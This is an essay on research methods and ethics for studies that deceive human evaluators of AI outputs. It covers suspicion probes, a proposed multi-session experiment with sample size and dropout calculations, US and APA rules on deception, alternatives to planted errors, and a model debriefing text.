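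There is better evidence on how doubters behave when researchers claim that an AI is a person. In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) gave 148 people a programming tutorial with feedback written by a language model. They told 50 of them that a human teaching assistant had written the feedback, and 23 (46%) did not believe this. People who were told that the feedback came from an AI mostly believed it, since this was true and therefore easier to believe.

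Participants who disbelieved the human label wrote shorter and simpler programs than those who knew an AI was responding, with the same delay. In a later survey, 26% of the disbelievers said they had skimmed the feedback, compared with 7% to 10% in the other groups. An evaluator who thinks a study is a sham might similarly lose interest and stop checking.

Morris and Maes could not randomly assign people to disbelieve the label, so the comparison is not conclusive. Less motivated people may have been both quicker to doubt the label and less willing to work. Believers and disbelievers had similar programming experience and similar opinions of AI and teaching assistants beforehand. This makes the explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

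### Why suspicion questions miss doubters

Researchers often ask participants at the end of an experiment whether they suspected anything. The Association for Psychological Science points out that nobody has experimentally validated these questions, despite decades of use, so it is unclear whether they measure suspicion reliably.

One problem is that people hide what they know. Ortmann and Hertwig describe two experiments by Newberry (1973), in which an accomplice told participants about the study in advance. When the researchers later asked participants whether they had known anything beforehand, between about 30% and 80% denied it, depending on the circumstances. In an experiment by Taylor and Shepperd (1996), participants talked while the researcher was out of the room and worked out that they were being deceived. None mentioned it when the researcher asked. They may have wanted to be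 polite, or worried about spoiling the study.

The answers also depend on what counts as suspicion. A 1967 review cited by Ortmann and Hertwig found that a median of 4% of participants were suspicious, while later studies with different criteria typically found between a third and two thirds. In the first experiment by Rahwan and colleagues, 17% of participants suspected some kind of deception, but only 4% suspected that the stated purpose was false. *Suspicion About Suspicion Probes* proposes a definition of suspicion, which could make these figures easier to compare.

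People may also report doubts they never had during the task. Asking "Did you doubt that the AI was real?" suggests that it might not have been. Learning the truth can have the same effect. This may have happened in the study by Gressel and colleagues, where nearly all participants picked out their AI partner once they knew they had one. *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion* notes that in several studies, people who reported suspicion had behaved as if they were deceived. Doubts that began only after the task would explain this, but the researchers found no evidence that people overreport suspicion for this reason.

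If both kinds of error occur, they can hide a large effect. Suppose that 30 of 100 evaluators doubt that an AI is real and accept 40% of its wrong outputs, while the other 70 believe it is real and accept 60%, a difference of 20 percentage points. If 15 of the doubters don't report their doubts and 15 of the believers claim doubts they did not have, the 30 people who report doubts will have accepted 50% of the wrong outputs, and the other 70 about 56%. The measured difference would be only about 6 points. Some findings that suspicion does not affect behaviour could therefore be due to poor measurement.

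The timing and wording of a question can reduce one of these errors. Smith and colleagues asked participants to describe in their own words what the chatbot had been trying to achieve before revealing its hidden aim. An open question does not suggest an answer, and asking it before the reveal means the truth cannot influence what participants remember. This method still misses participants who prefer not to share their suspicions.

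Some researchers leave suspicious participants out of their results, as Bernstein and colleagues did with the radiologist who had partly guessed the purpose of their X-ray study. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn how people behave when they believe the AI is real. But the people most likely to notice a fake AI may also be the most likely to notice a real AI's mistakes, so leaving them out could make evaluators as a whole look easier to mislead than they are.

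## How to test for lasting harm and how to avoid it

Researchers could test whether deception harms later oversight by observing deceived evaluators when they later work with a real AI system. In the experiment proposed here, they would measure what evaluators do as well as what they say, and try to separate distrust of AI from distrust of researchers.

### The first session

Each evaluator reviews 40 answers to factual questions, 12 of them wrong, and accepts or rejects each one. Researchers assign evaluators to five groups at random.

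| Group | What evaluators see | What they hear before | What they hear afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural errors | A real model's unaltered answers | The answers come from a real model | Which answers were wrong |
| Forewarning | Fake outputs | Researchers planted some errors | Which errors researchers planted |
| Outcome debriefing | The same fake outputs | The answers come from a real model | Which errors researchers planted |
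| Process debriefing | The same fake outputs | The answers come from a real model | Which errors researchers planted, and how false information can go on shaping beliefs |
| No AI | The questions alone | There is no AI in this session | The right answers |

The natural errors come from a small language model that gets about 30% of such questions wrong unaided. To make the fake outputs, researchers take correct answers from a better model and alter 12 of them. The two sets of errors should be equally hard to spot. Researchers can check this beforehand by asking other people to look for both. If the planted errors were cruder, evaluators would notice more of them, which could explain any difference in later trust.

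Both debriefings mark the planted errors, so they differ only in whether they explain belief perseverance. If only one marked the errors, the benefit of marking them could be mistaken for a benefit of the explanation.

The group that sees no AI outputs provides the baseline. If evaluators who received an outcome debriefing later trust AI as much as those who saw natural errors, neither group may have lost any trust, or the deceived evaluators may have gone on treating the planted errors as real. Only a comparison with the baseline group can distinguish between these explanations.

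### The later sessions

One day, one week and four weeks later, evaluators work with a different, real AI system that gets 80% of its cases right. A team at another university recruits them and runs these sessions, so evaluators who have stopped believing the first team have less reason to doubt the second.

The second team does not mention the connection between the studies. Many researchers would not count this omission as deception, but the teams should still ask participants at the start for permission to invite them to other studies, and tell them about the connection after the last session.

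Evaluators can accept each output or pay one point to send it to an expert, who catches every error. Accepting a wrong output costs four points in half of the cases and eight in the other half, and the screen shows which penalty applies. Points convert into pay. Under the checking rule, evaluators who cannot tell good outputs from bad should accept outputs with the four-point penalty, because the 80% chance that an output is correct is above the 75% threshold. They should send outputs with the eight-point penalty to the expert, because the threshold there is 87.5%. Evaluators therefore lose money if they trust the AI too little in the four-point cases or too much in the eight-point cases.

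The researchers record the share of right outputs each evaluator accepts, the share of wrong ones, and the total points lost. Each output sent to the expert loses one point, and each wrong output accepted loses a larger penalty. Suppose ten of 50 outputs are wrong. An evaluator who accepts 36 right ones and five wrong ones sends nine to the expert. With a four-point penalty, this evaluator loses 9 + (5 × 4) = 29 points. A warier evaluator who accepts 28 right ones and three wrong ones sends 19 to the expert and loses 31 points. With an eight-point penalty, the totals are 49 and 43, so the warier evaluator does better.

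Each session needs about 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong. With only five wrong outputs, one lucky guess would change an evaluator's score by 20 percentage points.

Evaluators should not see the expert's answers until the study ends, because those who sent more outputs to the expert would learn faster how reliable the system is. Even without this feedback, the first-day session might change how evaluators behave in later sessions. Researchers can check this by inviting some evaluators, chosen at random, to the four-week session only.

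The team also needs to know whether evaluators believe the system is real. After each session, the team can ask an open question about what evaluators thought was happening, and save any direct question for the end of the last session. If deceived evaluators send off more outputs and also doubt that the system exists, they may distrust researchers more than AI. But nobody has validated such questions, so the answers can only support an interpretation.

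### What each comparison would show

Researchers ask everyone how many of 100 similar questions a typical AI system would answer correctly. They ask this before the first task, before the debriefing and after it. The later team asks the same question about its own system before evaluators start work. Researchers use these estimates, together with behaviour in the later sessions, to test the four premises separately. Each test compares evaluators who received an outcome debriefing with those who saw no AI.

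| Premise | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators form views about AI from fake outputs | Deceived evaluators give lower estimates just before the debriefing | Both groups give similar estimates |
| The views survive the debriefing | Their estimates are still lower afterwards | Their estimates return to the baseline |
| The views carry over to other systems | They expect less of the new system and accept fewer of its outputs | They treat the new system as the baseline group does |
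| The carry-over makes reliance worse | Their total cost is higher | Their total cost is similar or lower |

These results apply if the fake outputs made AI look bad. If the outputs made AI look good, the harmful change would be higher estimates and more acceptance.

Comparing the two debriefings isolates the effect of explaining belief perseverance. Comparing forewarned evaluators with those who received an outcome debriefing shows the effect of having believed that the errors were real. This second comparison is partly confounded, because people who know about planted errors also look at the outputs differently.

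The natural-errors group helps separate the effect of deception from the effect of seeing any errors. If evaluators become equally wary in every group that saw errors, ending deception would not prevent that wariness. Evaluators who saw natural errors would have some reason to be wary, though, because a real model made those errors.

### How many evaluators it would take

It is harder to show that an effect is absent than that it exists, because a small experiment can easily find no significant difference even when there is one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains how to show that a difference is too small to matter. Researchers choose the smallest difference they would care about, then run two one-sided tests to rule out anything larger, one in each direction.

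Suppose the smallest difference of interest is 0.2 standard deviations. If evaluators' acceptance rates for right outputs have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, this is a difference of four points. A system that gives 800 right answers in 1,000 would then cause 32 unnecessary checks. The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / 0.2².

Here *z*₁ is 1.645, the value for a one-sided test at the 5% level. An 80% chance of success leaves a 20% chance of failure. If there is no true difference, that 20% splits evenly between the two directions, so *z*₂ is 1.282, the value for 10%. The result is 2 × 2.927² / 0.04, or about 429 people per group.

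With groups of this size, the experiment succeeds only if the observed difference is smaller than about 0.09 standard deviations. If the true difference is 0.1, which is well inside the limit, the chance of success falls from 80% to about 43%. Restoring it to 80% would take 1,237 people per group. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, an online tool for planning trials, warns that optimistic plans most often fail because they underestimate the true difference.

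Some participants will not come back. In the trust-game study by Jamison and colleagues, just under 55% returned after three to four weeks. At that rate, each group must start with about 785 people, or 3,925 across all five groups. If only 8% dropped out, as in Barrera and Simpson's study, 467 per group would be enough, or 2,335 in total.

Recruiting 3,925 radiologists is unrealistic. With 50 specialists per group at the final session, an experiment could rule out only differences above about 0.59 standard deviations, nearly three times the original limit. It makes sense to start with ordinary computer users and then run a smaller study of specialists, who could differ because they have more experience with AI.

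### Who comes back

Recruiting extra people makes up for the number of evaluators who drop out, but the results could still be biased, because those whose trust suffers most may be the least willing to take part in another study of AI.

Suppose deception badly shakes 20% of evaluators, who then accept 60% of correct outputs, while everyone else accepts 85%. The deceived group's true average is 80%, five points below the baseline. If 15% of the shaken evaluators and 65% of the others return, the overall return rate is 55%, but only about one in 18 of those who return is shaken. The returning evaluators average 83.6%, so the measured gap is only 1.4 points. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the true difference is 0.25 standard deviations but the measured difference is 0.07, and researchers would probably conclude that deception does no harm worth worrying about.

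Equal return rates would not rule this out. The baseline group might also have a 55% return rate for unrelated reasons, such as exams. Opposite effects on different people can also cancel out, as they partly did for women and men in the trust-game study.

Researchers can use the first session's estimates to check whether the people whose trust fell most were the ones who didn't return. But the surest way to limit the distortion from dropout is to keep most people in the study. If the missing evaluators would have accepted correct outputs at a rate 25 percentage points lower than those who returned, losing 45% of the group would distort its average by about 11 points, while losing 8% would distort it by two. Paying most of the fee at the last session could keep more people in the study, though the payment would have to be a reward for staying and not a penalty for leaving.

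### What the rules require

The American Psychological Association's ethics code sets four conditions for deception, which Um takes as the starting point for an argument about honesty in research:

- The study's scientific, educational or applied value justifies the deception.
- No effective method without deception is feasible.
- Researchers don't expect the study to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.
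- Researchers explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when each person finishes and at the latest when data collection ends, and let people withdraw their data.

The code also asks psychologists to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know participants have. This duty could apply in the proposed experiment, because the researchers might discover after a day that an outcome debriefing has left participants with false beliefs. An independent monitor could watch for serious harm, and everyone should receive the fullest debriefing after the last session. Until researchers know more, they should avoid recruiting people who use AI for decisions where mistakes are dangerous.

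The final deadline is too late for many oversight experiments. A study of radiologists might collect data for six months, and a doctor who took part in the first week could use real AI for the rest of that time while holding a false belief about it. Researchers may want to delay debriefing because debriefed doctors talk to their colleagues. They could instead debrief each doctor immediately after participation and ask for secrecy, though some doctors might still talk.

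US federal rules are looser about timing. They treat deception as a change to informed consent, which an institutional review board (a committee that approves research on people) can allow. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, *45 CFR Subtitle A* (2019), the board must find that the study poses no more than minimal risk, that it could not practicably be done without the change, and that the change will not harm participants' rights and welfare. Studies that use identifiable data must meet a further condition. Participants must also receive further relevant information afterwards "whenever appropriate", but the rules set no deadline and leave the board to decide what is appropriate. Northeastern University's guidance for its researchers, *Waiver or alteration of informed consent* (2023), interprets this condition as a requirement to debrief people after deception.

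A board that alters the consent process, rather than waiving consent, must still ensure that people are told what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding whether to take part. It is hard to say what an evaluator would want to know. A radiologist might not mind learning that a program was fictitious, but might mind a great deal that the study measured radiologists' mistakes rather than the program's. Um objects to relying on researchers' predictions of what participants will mind, because a participant may care a great deal about something the researchers thought trivial.

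Some studies are exempt from full review. Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions* reproduces the exemption for brief, harmless tasks with adults, such as playing an online game. It covers deception only if people are told in advance that they will be unaware of or misled about the study's nature or purpose, and agree to take part. A federal advisory committee interprets "brief" as a few minutes to a few hours on a single day, although data collection may take longer. The task must also be unlikely to cause significant lasting harm. No direct evidence exists on whether experiments with fake outputs cause such harm, so a review board has to guess at what the proposed experiment would measure.

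Both sets of rules may change. The US Department of Health and Human Services is considering wider exemptions for certain low-risk research, according to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* from APLU, an association of public universities, lists a change to the exemptions at the proposed-rule stage. The American Psychological Association was also still revising its code in August 2026, according to its *Ethics Committee Presents*. A December 2024 draft of the code keeps the limits on deception but would ask psychologists to correct the misconceptions that participants express, and evaluators who accept a fake output without noticing anything wrong may not express any.

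### Evaluators who quit early

Online experiments often fail to debrief everyone. A participant who closes the browser halfway through has seen fake outputs but never reaches the explanation. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research*, a critical review, examined 42 published online studies of cooperation and similar behaviour in which researchers had deceived participants. Fourteen reported debriefing people, generally after the task or the whole survey, and none described a way to reach those who left early. When the reviewers wrote to these researchers, 56% replied, and all confirmed that people who dropped out were not debriefed.

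A "leave the study" button that opens the debriefing is easy to add, but it only works if people click it. A script that shows the debriefing when the window closes can fail if the browser blocks it. The reviewers prefer to collect email addresses in advance and store them separately from the data. Each participant receives a random code for taking part and a separate link for withdrawing data, so researchers can debrief everyone without knowing who gave which answers. If a recruitment platform forbids collecting addresses, researchers can usually send the debriefing through the platform.

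The people who quit an oversight experiment may include those most annoyed by the AI's mistakes, and they would leave believing the mistakes were real.

### Alternatives to deception

For many questions about oversight, researchers can avoid or limit deception, although each alternative makes the task less realistic in some way.

| Method | What evaluators may wrongly believe | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
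| Real errors from real models | Nothing, if researchers explain how they chose the outputs | Errors are more common than at work, and researchers cannot choose their type |
| An announced share of planted errors | Little, though they may misjudge which errors are planted | Evaluators search harder than they would at work |
| Prior consent to unspecified deception | That fake outputs are real | Evaluators may doubt everything, including what is true |

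*Real errors* are the best choice when researchers can find enough of them. If errors are rare, researchers can run the model on thousands of cases overnight, pick out the errors, and tell evaluators that the selection contains more of them than usual. The cases need known answers, which can be expensive to get in medicine. A weaker model would supply errors faster, but its errors might be easier to spot.

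Planted errors let researchers show the same X-ray with a right verdict to some doctors and a wrong one to others. Researchers can often make the same comparison using real models' mistakes instead. If one model gets an X-ray right and another gets it wrong, they can show each verdict to half of the doctors and truthfully tell them that the verdicts come from several models.

*Announcing the share of planted errors* resembles a drug trial in which patients know their chance of receiving a placebo. The World Bank's *(Mis)Leading from Behind (the Scene)*, a blog post about experiments in economics, argues that such trials deceive no one because every participant knows the odds. Researchers should announce a probability, such as a 15% chance that they altered any given output, rather than a total. An evaluator who knows there are exactly six planted errors can stop looking after finding the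 sixth.

The announcement will change how suspicious evaluators are. An evaluator with a d′ of 1.5 who considers false alarms and misses equally bad, and who uses the best threshold for each error rate, catches about 11% of errors when 5% of outputs are wrong but 34% when 15% are wrong. The experiment would triple the detection rate without any improvement in skill. Researchers who also record false alarms can calculate d′, which should stay the same as long as people try equally hard in both settings, and use it to estimate how the evaluator would do at the lower error rate.

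*Prior consent* to being deceived respects people's choice more than unannounced deception does, and it can qualify a study for the federal exemption. But it doesn't prevent the deception from creating false beliefs about AI. Um also doubts that anyone can give informed consent to a particular deception in advance, since the deception usually wouldn't work if people knew what it was.

Ortmann and Hertwig found that definite warnings tend to change behaviour more than vague ones. The exemption requires a definite warning that participants *will* be unaware or misled, which may reduce realism more than the vague sentence on many consent forms.

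Some questions may still need deception. For example, researchers may have no other way to learn how unsuspecting doctors respond to a dangerous error that no available model makes often enough to study.

### A debriefing for evaluators

When researchers do use fake outputs, the debriefing should repair an evaluator's view of AI systems as well as correct individual answers. Here is how one might begin after a session in which researchers altered a real model's answers:

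> You reviewed 40 answers from an AI system. We changed 12 of its right answers into wrong ones. The next screen marks those 12 and gives the correct answers. Without our changes, the system is right on 90% of questions like these. You really did accept seven of the 12 errors, and similar errors could fool you again. But we chose how many errors to plant, so you can't use that number to judge how often AI systems are wrong. People often keep an impression after they learn that the evidence for it was false, partly because they have thought of reasons why it should be true. You may have thought of reasons why this system was failing, but we wrote those failures.

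Evaluators should see their own results in private. Any accuracy figure they receive must come from tests on similar cases. If the AI never existed, the debriefing should say so and add that the session was not evidence about any real system. If researchers secretly instructed a real model to mislead, they should show evaluators the instructions and acknowledge that a model can mislead people convincingly when told to.

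After reading this, evaluators practise on about 20 unaltered outputs from a real system and learn the right answer after each one. They need this feedback because people often fail to notice an unreliable adviser without it. Twenty outputs were enough to bring the evaluator in the earlier example back to the threshold, but people who update their beliefs more slowly would need more.

A random set of 20 practice outputs could mislead some evaluators again. If the system is right 80% of the time, about one evaluator in five would see 14 or fewer right answers by chance. Researchers can avoid this by giving everyone a set with exactly 16 right answers and explaining that they chose it to match the system's measured accuracy. Practice also lets suspicious evaluators judge the system for themselves, although they could suspect that the practice outputs are fake too.

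Researchers have tested some parts of this debriefing, but not with evaluators of AI.

| Part of the debriefing | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Marking every fake output | Tested on false details about a filmed theft, where it worked in combination with a longer explanation |
| Giving the real system's accuracy | Inferred: people seem to drop a false belief more easily when they learn what is true instead |
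| Explaining belief perseverance | Tested on false scores, where it generally corrected people's views of their own ability |
| Saying which lessons remain true | Inferred from the difference between the planted error rate and the evaluator's genuine performance |
| Practice with feedback on a real system | Feedback has helped people judge an adviser during a task, but its use to repair trust after deception is untested |

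The parts of the debriefing might also interfere with each other. Reminding evaluators that similar errors could fool them again may increase the general suspicion that the accuracy figure is meant to reduce. *Debriefing and Post-Experimental Procedures* (2023), a handbook chapter on research methods, recommends that researchers keep testing their end-of-study procedures. The proposed experiment could test the parts together by adding a sixth group that sees the same fake outputs and receives the whole debriefing, including the practice.

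Researchers who cannot run such an experiment can still ask evaluators, before the task and again after the debriefing, how accurate they expect a real system to be. If an evaluator's two estimates are far apart, the researchers can discuss the difference with the evaluator before he or she goes back to work.
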